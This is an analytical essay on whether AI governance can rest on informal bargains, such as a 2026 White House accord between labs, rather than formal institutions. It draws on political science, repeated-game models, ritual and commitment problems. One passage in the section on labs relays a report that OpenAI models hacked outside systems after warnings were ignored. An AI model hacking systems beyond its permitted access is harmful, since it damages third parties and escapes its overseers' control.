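# Does durable AI governance need formal institutions, or can informal bargains sustain it?

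## What formal institutions and informal bargains are, and who the parties are in AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of controls and audits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The accord is public and signed, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out.

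AI governance is the rules, bodies and understandings through which people try to steer the development of AI and limit the harm it does. Some political orders have lasted for generations without a written constitution, an independent court or a regulator, because the powerful kept to unwritten rules and renewed their bargains in regular, often ceremonial, dealings. Much of the debate about AI governance nonetheless assumes that oversight needs laws and agencies to last. Whether oversight of advanced AI could last in the same way as those political orders depends on what makes people keep a promise once they would rather break it. The Accord is a useful example because it falls on different sides of two distinctions that people tend to treat as one.

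Scholars have often distinguished formal from informal institutions by whether their rules are written down. Grzymala-Busse (2004), in *Informal Institutions and the Post-Communist State*, contrasts "parchment" institutions, such as constitutions and regulatory frameworks, with "graffiti" ones, such as local customs and reputations. The other distinction is whether an outsider enforces the rules or only the parties do. In many familiar cases the two distinctions coincide. A tenancy agreement is written and a court will enforce it, while neighbouring ranchers settle quarrels over stray cattle by unwritten customs that they enforce on one another. But a mafia boss who punishes cheats among his associates is an outsider enforcing unwritten rules, and the Accord is a written text that its signers must enforce themselves. Elon Musk, one of the signers, described the arrangement as "grading each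 other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, Helmke and Levitsky (2003) define formal institutions as rules that people openly codify and communicate through channels widely accepted as official. They define informal institutions as "socially shared rules, usually unwritten", that people create, communicate and enforce outside those channels. They rejected a definition based on enforcement because mafia bosses are third-party enforcers, yet hardly anyone thinks of mafias as formal institutions, and because state officials themselves sometimes enforce informal rules, as in organised corruption.

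That objection is sound for cataloguing the unwritten rules of politics but less helpful for judging what will last. If codification is the test, the Accord looks formal, and a written promise that a company can drop without penalty belongs in the same category as a criminal statute. The definitions here therefore use both writing and enforcement. A *formal institution* is a body or rule set up in writing, with defined powers and a named enforcer other than the parties themselves. A mafia boss has no written powers, so this definition excludes him. An *informal bargain* is an understanding, written or not, that no court or regulator enforces and that holds only while the parties choose to keep it. Because its parties accepted its terms, it is narrower than an informal institution, which may be a custom that people grew up with and never agreed to. A *breach* is an act by one of the parties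 that breaks those terms. A bargain is *self-enforcing* if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

Helmke and Levitsky add two cautions that apply to AI. The first is that a common practice is an institution only if people who break it can expect some sanction from others. Men taking off their hats in church is an institution because others would disapprove if they did not, whereas diners take off their coats in a restaurant just because they are warm. Likewise, if every AI company tests its models before release simply because customers dislike faulty products, the testing is a common practice but not a bargain. It is a bargain only if a company that skipped the tests would expect someone to penalize it. The second caution is that a weak law does not mean an informal rule is working in its place, since there may be no binding rule of either kind.

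### How informal rules sit beside formal ones

Informal rules usually operate alongside formal ones, and Helmke and Levitsky sort them by whether the formal rules work and whether people want the results those formal rules would produce.

- *Complementary* informal institutions fill gaps in formal rules that work and that people broadly accept. The routines by which a large office gets through its day, most of them absent from any manual, are of this kind.
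- *Accommodating* ones arise where the formal rules work but people dislike the results and cannot change the rules. They respect the letter of the law and bend its spirit. Dutch officials, for instance, knowingly leave parts of the criminal law on soft drugs unenforced.
- *Competing* ones arise where formal rules are weak and people want something else, so that to follow one rule is to break another. Civil servants in Ghana told a researcher that they would lose standing at home if they put office rules before the duty to find jobs for relatives.
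- *Substitutive* ones deliver what a formal institution was supposed to deliver and did not. When the Peruvian army abandoned parts of the highlands during the Shining Path insurgency, peasants organised their own patrols.

The Accord is closest to the substitutive type, at least in the United States, where the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. The fit is inexact because there was no federal AI regulator to fail. The Accord could also be called accommodating, since Helmke and Levitsky observe that accommodating arrangements can stabilize formal institutions by dampening demands for change, and a voluntary pledge might dampen demands for a statute. They allow that one arrangement may belong to several types. The classification still matters because substitutive rules tend to lose their purpose when the formal institution begins to work, while complementary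 rules operate alongside it for as long as the gaps remain.

A formal or informal arrangement is *durable* if it can outlast a change of leaders, a shift of power and at least one serious breach. Age is weak evidence of durability. Helmke and Levitsky give the example of the *dedazo*, the norm that let Mexico's president pick candidates for office. It was part of a set of elite rules that governed for much of the twentieth century and then collapsed quickly in the 1990s. Foot-binding in China was centuries old and disappeared within a generation. The journal article *Formal and informal institutions* also disputes the common view that informal institutions change only slowly, and argues that state legislation can sometimes change them fast. A statute that the next legislature repeals was not durable either. The Accord will face its first test no later than January 2029, when Trump's term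 ends.

### Labs, states and the public

The parties to any bargain over AI are labs, states and the public. A *lab* is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Labs control the models and, perhaps more important for a bargain, hold most of the knowledge of what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the people best placed to act on the warnings were inside the company, and outsiders learned of them from a newspaper. Labs want states to give them room to build and rules they can plan around. Some officials suspect that labs also want rules that keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson,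 chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for such rules. Labs want customers and investors from the public, as well as its consent to the data centres in which their models run.

States control legislation, the courts, permits and public contracts, and they can compel testimony. Baker Botts expects an FTC investigation into several AI companies to force executives to testify and hand over documents, which no rival company could do. States want growth, an edge over other states and some protection from the technology's dangers from labs, and these aims conflict. The Korea Times describes Trump as urging unfettered development to outpace China and fuel the economy. Yet in June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine the most advanced models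 before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Governments want votes from the public, or at least acquiescence in states without free elections.

The public can give or withhold votes, purchases and local consent. It wants labs to keep their systems under control and leave people with work, and it wants the state to ensure both. Its consent to data centres has mattered. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes opposition to them as grassroots and bipartisan, and The Korea Times reports that electricity bills, water and land had made them an issue in midterm races in both parties. But nobody signs agreements on the public's behalf. Its many members disagree and learn of events late, so it is an open question whether the public is a party to the bargain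 or only the reason the other parties feel they need one.

The state complicates the definition of a formal institution because it is a party with its own interests and also runs the courts and agencies that would enforce a rule against the labs. An agency that a president can call off is hardly an enforcer "other than the parties". A fully formal institution therefore needs powers that the current government cannot waive to suit a deal it has just made, and a written guarantee may not be enough. Argentina's constitution promised its Supreme Court justices secure tenure, yet everyone expected each incoming government to stack the court, and Helmke found that the justices responded more regularly to that expectation than to the constitution.

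The arrangements around the Accord are far from such independence. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the nearest thing to an enforcer in the Accord's terms is a committee of each company's own board. In October 2026 Trump also announced a federal task force on AI, which has since adopted a charter that makes it an official body (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy and to report on risks and opportunities, and neither includes the power to penalise a lab. Between states the problem is worse, because no higher authority can compel the United States or China. An AI agreement between the two would therefore be close to an informal bargain, however long its text.

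### The positions

The case for formal institutions starts from incentives. Labs race one another, each gains by releasing sooner, and people outside the company bear much of the harm. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. If only the signers enforce a promise, a lab has little to fear from breaking it when doing so would benefit it most. The damage from a breach also grows as the models improve, a point that the computer scientist Robin Jia made to the same agency about the recent hacking incidents. The parties also cannot punish breaches they cannot see, whereas a regulator with a right to documents can inspect a lab's conduct, and a law can bind companies that never signed anything. One lab or one state may also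 pull far ahead. It would then no longer need the others' goodwill, and a bargain that rested on goodwill would end when the stakes were highest. A formal institution sets the penalty for a breach in advance and makes someone other than the parties responsible for enforcing it, including against people who took office long after the rule was made.

The case for informal bargains draws on writers with different concerns. Scholars of comparative politics argue that written rules bind only where the powerful want them to, as the Argentine justices knew, so it is the understanding beneath them that has to last. According to a summary by the governance research service GSDRC, Stefan Lindemann (2008) argues that in post-colonial Africa, bargains that included the main elites could bring stability, while bargains that excluded some of them led towards civil war. Defenders of the present American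 approach add that it leaves room for innovation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the engineer Shri Narayanan told Associated Press the Accord tries to balance regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including innovation in safety, and that the US vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In game theory, a bargain can enforce itself if the parties are few, keep dealing with each other, share knowledge of the rules, and can quickly detect breaches and retaliate, provided that no party is about to dominate and the bargain survives changes in leadership.

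On this view, regular meetings serve part of the function of a court. A *ritual* here is a public, repeated and recognisable act that shows everyone present where the parties stand and what they have accepted. It produces *common knowledge*: everyone knows the terms, everyone knows that the others know them, and so on, so a party that breaks them cannot credibly claim a misunderstanding. The Accord's signers agreed to meet regularly. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and accepted dates for the first steps, including hiring outside auditors by the end of that month. A defender of informal bargains would say that this meeting shows the arrangement working, and that it took nine weeks when a statute might have taken years. The defender would also say that states dealing with each other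 have nothing else to rely on.

A middle position holds that informal bargains come first and that lawmakers later write them into law. Helmke and Levitsky give the example of Mexico in the 1990s, where the electoral courts lacked credibility. The national government and an opposition party settled disputed elections through "gentleman's agreements", which served as a "way station" until the formal bodies became credible. The Accord's signers left open a similar possibility, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the pact only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Voluntary commitments may also gain legal weight without legislation. Lawyers argue in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can over time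 shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a company was careless may look to those expectations. On this middle view, a serious breach need not mean the bargain has failed, since it may finally persuade a legislature to act. Of the other two camps, one expects the remaining parties to punish the offender and carry on, and the other expects that they will be unable to.

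## Theory: when an agreement holds without an outside enforcer

Whether the remaining parties will punish an offender depends on what the offender stood to gain and what they would lose by punishing it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, examine this with *repeated games*, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and remember what happened before.

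### Two labs and a promise of restraint

Two hypothetical labs have promised each other to test every new model thoroughly before release. In each period, such as the time between model generations, a lab either shows restraint and does the tests, or races and skips them. The numbers are invented and represent whatever the labs value.

| | Lab B shows restraint | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shows restraint** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
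| **Lab A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the labs face this choice only once, neither has a reason to keep its promise. Lab A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

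Repetition changes the calculation because a lab that races today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each lab shows restraint until the other breaks the promise, and then races for ever. A lab's *discount factor*, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on gains one period away. If d is 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now, and a gain of 10 two periods away is worth 8.1. A lab's d is low if its managers are impatient, or if they doubt that there will be a next period because the company may fail, a new government may scrap the deal, or one lab may win the race outright.

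A lab that keeps the promise gets 3 in every period. The sum 3 + 3d + 3d² + … comes to 3/(1 − d). A lab that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which comes to 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. A party that breaks the agreement gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). When d is 0.5, those later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2, equal to the immediate gain.

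Above that threshold the promise is self-enforcing, but it is not yet durable, because a single breach, even an accidental one, sets both labs racing forever. A milder rule would let them return to restraint after a limited period of racing. With these numbers, one period of punishment is too little, because the breaker gains 2 today and loses only 2 tomorrow, which it values less. Two periods are enough if d + d² is at least 1, which requires a d of at least about 0.62. The milder rule therefore works only if the labs are more patient than the harsher rule requires.

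### A breach that nobody sees

So far the other lab has learned of the breach before the next period begins. Now suppose that it finds out only after k periods. Its own return falls to 0 in the meantime, so it will know that something is wrong, but it may not be able to tell a broken promise from bad luck or a better competitor. The breaker collects 5 in each of those k periods and 1 in every period afterwards:

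5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k/(1 − d).

Keeping the promise is still worth 3/(1 − d). Multiplying both values by 1 − d turns the condition for restraint into 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 0.5. A lag of 4 periods requires d to be at least about 0.84 (the fourth root of 0.5), and a lag of 12 requires about 0.94.

If d reflects only the chance that the labs' dealings continue into the next period, then d^k is the chance that they are still dealing with each other when the breach comes to light. Restraint holds if that chance is at least one half. If each period is a month and a breach stays hidden for a year, the labs can tolerate a risk of up to about 5.6% a month that their dealings end. With these payoffs, the punishment must also last longer than the breach stayed hidden, which limits how forgiving the labs can be. Shortening the lag makes the promise easier to keep, even if the penalty stays the same.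 Halving the lag from 12 periods to 6 lowers the required d from 0.94 to 0.89.

### More parties

In principle, the number of parties need not matter. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) cites a 1986 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that any number of patient players can sustain cooperation in virtually any repeated game. But the result requires the players to be well informed about one another, and six labs have fifteen relationships to watch, compared with one for two labs. Each of the six may also leave the punishing to the others if punishing a violator would hurt the lab that does it.

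A larger group is also more likely to contain someone who leaves. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, every breach is detected at once, and everyone goes back to racing if any party leaves. Suppose also that each of the other parties has a 5% chance per period of leaving for its own reasons, such as a new chief executive. Because the bargain may end before a lab receives its benefits, the condition with n parties becomes d × 0.95^(n − 1) ≥ 0.5. Two parties need a d of about 0.53, and six need about 0.65. With fifteen parties, no amount of patience is enough. A bargain that survived one departure would be easier to sustain, but the remaining labs would have to show restraint while the lab that left raced.

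A larger group can, however, punish cheating more effectively. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a reputation system may work only if it covers enough traders, because a cheat who loses one partner can find another unless the whole community shuts them out. Small numbers therefore matter most among the parties that have to keep the promise, and it may help if many others, such as customers, insurers or chip suppliers, can help punish a party that breaks it.

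### Many stable bargains

Fudenberg and Maskin's result is a version of the *folk theorem*. If the parties are patient enough, almost any pattern of results can be stable so long as each party does better than it could secure on its own. Either lab can always secure 1 by racing. Mutual restraint, which gives each lab 3, can therefore be stable. A lopsided bargain can be stable too, such as one in which Lab B always shows restraint and Lab A races in every other period. Lab A then averages 4 and Lab B averages 1.5. Lab B may resent the terms, but 1.5 is still better than 1. By the same calculation as before, neither lab gains by breaking this bargain once d reaches about 0.84. Permanent racing is also stable, whatever the value of d.

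So when Lab A races in one of its permitted periods, it breaks the equal bargain but complies with the lopsided one. If the two labs believe they are in different bargains, Lab B will punish conduct that Lab A thinks is allowed, and Lab A will treat the punishment as a breach. More patience does not help, because the labs need the same definition of a breach and each needs to know that the other has it.

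### How ritual makes common knowledge

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explains how people come to have knowledge of this kind. He starts from coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do. Joining a protest against a dictator is an example, since a small crowd is easier to arrest. For people to turn out, everyone must hear the call, and it must be common knowledge that everyone has heard it.

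His example is a pair of colleagues on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink, and each colleague wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on the bus, because neither is sure that the other heard it, or that the other knows they both heard it. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, the doubt disappears. This partly answers the objection that nobody reasons through endless layers of "I know that she knows", since a glance can establish all the layers at once.

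Chwe argues that a public ceremony works like eye contact between two people, by letting each person in a crowd know that the others are paying attention. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had explained royal progresses, monarchs' showy journeys through their realms, by the sacred meaning of their symbols. Chwe emphasizes the size of the audience. Each onlooker could see that the others were looking and knew that people further along the road would see the same thing. Group dancing works similarly. Anyone whose attention wandered would spoil the pattern, so every dancer knows that the rest are paying attention.

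Publicity can matter even when the facts are the same. In 1977 the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread, which it had long held constant, and major riots followed. Later it gradually made the loaves smaller and replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice the change in their own loaves but could not tell how many others had noticed. Similarly, a government that extracts identical promises from six labs in separate private meetings has not created common knowledge, because no lab knows what the others accepted. A joint public signing would create common knowledge, at least about the text.

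What a ceremony can achieve depends on the kind of problem the labs have. Chwe separates coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party gains by breaking the promise whatever the others do. A ceremony can't remove that gain, but if a lab that broke the agreement alone got 2 instead of 5 in the example, each lab would prefer restraint as long as the other showed it. Common knowledge of that preference would then be enough to sustain the agreement without any punishment. People can badly misjudge what others want. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Lab leaders might likewise overestimate how much their rivals want to race, in which case public statements could do much to secure restraint.

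If the payoffs are as in the table, ritual has a narrower use. Chwe notes that sanctions raise their own coordination problem, because people usually want to join in punishing only if others do. A regular public meeting lets the parties see whether the others are ready to punish, but it can also show them that the bargain is failing. Chwe cites Michel Foucault's account of public executions, where the crowd that the authorities had gathered to frighten sometimes revolted. Most of Chwe's evidence comes from reinterpreting cases like these and from the pricing of television advertisements. It makes his mechanism plausible but does not show whether ceremonies make bargains last longer.

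### Coalitions that anyone can leave

The labs in the example can only race or hold back, but powerful parties can also pool their resources, walk out or fight. *Feudal political economy* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) models these options with medieval lords who each have land and soldiers and no stable institution above them.

A would-be ruler approaches the lords one at a time. A lord who joins the coalition commits all his resources to it and receives a share of the total. If a lord refuses, the ruler tries to conquer him, which requires the unanimous support of a group of existing members. Any of these members may instead rebel and leave with whatever he can take back. The ruler can also cut a lord's share after promising it. These rounds repeat indefinitely, and the realm ends up either as a single coalition of all the lords or in fragments.

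Unity is more likely when the lords' resources are large, since there is more to share. It is also more likely when the ruler cannot easily hold on to what a lord has contributed. A ruler who could keep most of a rebel's land would let him rebel, since losing him would do little harm and would leave one fewer member to pay. When a lord can take his resources with him, the ruler keeps the bargain so that he stays. Unity also depends on the weakest members, because if the poorest fighter is worth paying to stay, so is everyone else.

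By this reasoning, castles should have held feudal realms together, because they protected a lord's land from the king. England had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones by 1154. Trebuchets, siege engines that arrived at the end of the twelfth century, were so expensive that they mainly helped kings. Desierto and Koyama expect that they caused more rebellions by tempting kings to break their bargains. King John, the first English king to use them on a large scale, did face a great revolt. But one king is weak evidence, and his barons also resented how much he made them pay.

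Armed conflict was still common under such bargains. By Desierto and Koyama's count, England had at least one significant internal armed conflict in 14% of the years between 1066 and 1500, or 20% excluding years when it was at war in France or Scotland. But a breach seldom ended the relationship. Ranulf, Earl of Chester, rebelled against King Stephen, made peace and rebelled again, and the king never tried to kill him or take all his lands. This resembles the milder rule in the two-lab example, under which the parties return to cooperation after a period of conflict.

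Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Desierto and Koyama hold each lord's resources constant, which is reasonable for medieval farming but not for companies whose strength can change greatly between meetings. They also allow only one would-be ruler at a time, which leaves out civil wars between rival claimants. Their point about exit still applies. A government has more reason to keep its word to a lab that could move its engineers and models abroad than to one whose models it could seize.

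### What an institution can add without force

The parties to all these bargains need to agree on what counts as a breach and to learn when one happens. An institution can help with either task even if it cannot compel anyone.

Milgrom and colleagues consider merchants who seldom trade with the same person twice. Reputation can still keep them honest if the next merchant a cheat meets knows what he did and punishes him for it. But if no two merchants ever meet again and each knows only about his own past deals, they can't tell whom to punish, so everyone cheats at every opportunity.

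Their remedy is a judge who keeps records, modelled on the private judges who applied the "law merchant", a commercial code of medieval Europe. The judge cannot seize goods or jail anyone, and the system works in steps:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If so, there is no honest trade between them.
2. If one trader cheats, the victim can complain to the judge, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand.
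3. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages.
4. The cheat may refuse to pay. The judge then records the unpaid judgment, and future partners who ask about him will learn of it.

Traders make enquiries partly because only those who do can complain, and victims complain because the damages exceed the cost of complaining. Cheats pay because staying in business is worth more to them than the money. The damages must therefore be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that a cheat would rather pay than leave the trade. In one example, a discount factor of 0.9 is enough to keep traders honest even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, an enquiry costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages paid is lost before reaching the victim.

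Judges can be corrupt too. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist a judge who threatens to damage an honest trader's reputation unless he pays a bribe. If traders expect one payment to lead to endless demands, they refuse to pay, and the judge only loses fees. It is harder to stop a cheat from paying the judge to hide his record, because both of them gain, and Milgrom and colleagues leave that problem open. An auditor hired by a lab to report on the lab's conduct could face the same temptation.

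The history behind the model is disputed. The model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that doubts the law merchant existed as a legal code. The model shows that records could keep traders honest without force, but the fairs are poor evidence that records alone ever did. Milgrom and colleagues also argue that as trade grew, courts that could seize property spared merchants the expense of checking on every partner, so the state made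 enforcement cheaper where some already existed.

Records of cheating are useful only if people agree on what cheating is. *What is Law?*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Weingast (2011), drops the assumption that they do. Its model has one seller and two buyers, and each buyer has a private view of what the seller owes them. The seller can save money by delivering badly, and only a boycott by both buyers will deter it. Suppose the price is 10, proper delivery costs the seller 6 and d is 0.9. Over two periods, the seller earns 15.2 by serving both buyers properly. If it cheats one buyer in the first period and only that buyer boycotts it in the second, it earns 17.6. If both buyers boycott it in the second period, it earns only 14.

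Neither buyer can tell whether the other will see a given delivery as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast add an outside body that only classifies conduct as wrongful or not. After a bad delivery, one buyer starts a boycott and announces that it is following this body's standard. The other joins if the standard covers enough of its own likely grievances. From then on, each buyer boycotts even when the other is the victim, because holding back would signal that the standard no longer served its interests. The other buyer would then stop boycotting too, and the seller could cheat both freely.

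For the boycott to work, the standard must have several qualities associated with the rule of law. It must be general enough to protect everyone whose help the boycott needs, and stable enough that a buyer who joins in punishment today will be protected in future. It must also give one clear answer in each case, whoever applies it, so somebody must make the final decision, and interested parties need a way to present their side. Companies that each let their own board interpret a shared promise would not meet the requirement for one clear answer, because the boards could interpret it differently. Hadfield and Weingast do not explain how the parties choose a standard, and they suggest, but do not prove, that some ambiguity would be tolerable.

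Under their requirement of generality, the standard has to protect only the people needed to carry out the punishment. If two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the model allows a standard that ignores wrongs done to a peasant. Similarly, a bargain that labs and states could enforce without the public might be just as stable if it ignored harm to the public.

Neither the record-keeper nor the classifying body is a formal institution as defined here, because the parties still enforce the agreement themselves. They are two of many possible arrangements between a bare promise and a regulator.

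### The first five conditions

These models supply five of the seven conditions for judging whether an informal bargain is likely to last.

- *Continued dealings*: the parties expect to go on needing one another for longer than a breach could stay hidden.
- *Few parties*: only a small number of parties could undo the bargain by leaving it. Outsiders who merely help with punishment do not count towards that number.
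- *Quick detection*: the others find out about a breach, and who committed it, before the breaker has gained more than they can take away.
- *Means of retaliation*: the others can deprive the breaker of something it values, and would rather do so than let the breach pass.
- *Shared knowledge of the rules*: the parties would classify the same acts as breaches, and each knows that the others would.

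Strength in one condition can make up for some weakness in another. For example, very patient parties can sustain an agreement even if breaches take a long time to detect. An outside body with no power of enforcement can shorten that delay by keeping records, and can settle what counts as a breach. But it cannot make a lab depend on its rivals' future cooperation, and its findings will not deter breaches if the other parties have nothing to withhold in response.

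## Theory: what happens to agreements when one party grows stronger

The two labs in the earlier example stayed equally strong throughout, so a lab that broke its promise was hurt by losing the other's cooperation. But racing might end that equality, and a lab that gets far enough ahead has little to fear from its rival's retaliation.

### A breach that could win the race

Keep the same payoffs: 3 each if both labs show restraint, 5 for a lab that races alone, and 1 each if both race. Now suppose that a breach has a probability p of giving the lab that commits it a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later period whatever the other lab does. If the lead does not come, both labs race from then on and get 1. In each later period the breaker can therefore expect 5p + 1(1 − p), which comes to 1 + 4p. Breaking the promise is worth

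5 + d(1 + 4p)/(1 − d),

and keeping it is still worth 3/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d gives the condition for restraint:

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d(1 + 4p), or 3 ≥ 5 − 4d(1 − p).

So d(1 − p) must be at least 0.5. If p is 0, the required d is 0.5, as before. It rises to about 0.67 when p is 0.25, and to about 0.83 when p is 0.4. Once p reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because the breaker can expect 3 in every later period, the same as if it had kept the promise, and it also keeps the extra 2 from the first period. When p is above 0.5, patience makes breaking the promise more attractive, since a patient lab gives more weight to the lead it hopes to win.

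Nobody knows p, so the labs have to act on guesses. If Lab A believes the next model could settle the race, it will race even if the belief is mistaken. If Lab B suspects that A believes this, B has a reason to race first.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes an extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Repeated dealings cannot protect the peace, however long they expect to be neighbours, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem explains many wars in its pure form. European leaders in July 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, but even they did not reason that one side would always want to attack, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes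 harder to settle.

### The commitment problem

Power can also shift without any breach, when one party grows faster than the other. This creates a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it will have reason to break once it is stronger. Fearon uses the idea to explain why a declining state might start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

An invented example shows how his model works. Two parties, A and B, divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. Either can start a fight, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on, but fighting permanently destroys a fifth of it. If d is 0.9, the benefits from all periods are worth a total of 10 in peace and 8 after a fight. A has a 30% chance of winning a fight in the current period and will have a 70% chance from the next period onwards.

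- If B fights now, it can expect 70% of 8, which is 5.6.
- If B waits, A can demand 0.56 a period from then on, because that is what A could expect from fighting. This leaves B with 0.44 a period. Even if A lets B have everything today, peace is worth only about 5 to B.

So B fights, although both would prefer a permanent split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. That split would be worth 4 to A and 6 to B, while fighting gives them 2.4 and 5.6. But B knows that A could get more than 0.4 from the next period onwards and would ask for it.

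The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose by ten percentage points in each of four periods, B could take the whole benefit in the meantime, and A would accept this because it would get more later. Peace would then be worth about 6.3 to B, more than the 5.6 it could get by fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a bargain generally breaks down when the rise in what one party can secure by force, from one period to the next, exceeds what the parties save by not fighting. In the sudden version of the example, the discounted rise is 2.64, which exceeds the saving of 2. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same mechanism in studies of revolutions, civil wars and high public debt.

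Reassurance does little to solve this problem. In Fearon's model, the states understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is bent on conquest, yet the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peace more than it fears an attack. Similarly, rivals could believe everything a lab's chief executive said about sharing power and still doubt that the company would accept the old terms once it no longer had to. A concession can also create the problem it was meant to solve. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides wanted to avoid.

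In this model, a shift in power does not always lead to war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue, as summarized in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that if others can fully observe an arms programme before it shifts the balance of power, they can deter it. On their account, war requires some uncertainty about the shift. For AI, this means that rivals would need to see a lab's preparations, such as a very large training run, as well as its breaches. A rising party could also limit its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often do this by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programmes, and asks why they do not always do so. Part of the difficulty is that the rising party has to give up its strength before the shift, because it could break a promise to do so once it is stronger.

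In Fearon's account of 1914, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. He does not claim that shifts of power usually cause wars by themselves.

How well the model fits AI depends on how large a lead could become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if AGI improved itself very quickly, the first company or country to build it might soon be able to dominate everyone else. Forethought presents the note as unfinished work and says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated the improvement would be. It considers a private company the least likely to become dominant, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can watch it and can seize it. A lab's chance of gaining a decisive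 lead may therefore be high against another lab but low against its government, which is one reason to want the government to enforce agreements between labs.

### The case that formal institutions solve the problem

The standard historical example is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gave the crown of James II to William and Mary. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, begin with the problem of lending to a king. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. But a king fighting for survival cares little about future loans, and rulers tended to default during wars. Rulers also turned on old lenders when they found new ones. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale.

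The early Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers even by these standards. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10% interest for one year. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal, and then paid no interest for several years. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans. Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Because Parliament represented people with wealth, lenders in effect gained a veto over default. Parliament also set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans. It would have had to stop payments if the government failed to pay its interest, so a default on old loans would have made it hard to use new ones.

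The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders believed the new promises. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterwards. North and Weingast's own figures partly support the second point, since the government was still paying 14% on some loans in 1694. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) adds that extra vetoes make a government more credible only under some alignments of partisan interests. A veto does little to protect lenders if the people who hold it would gain from a default.

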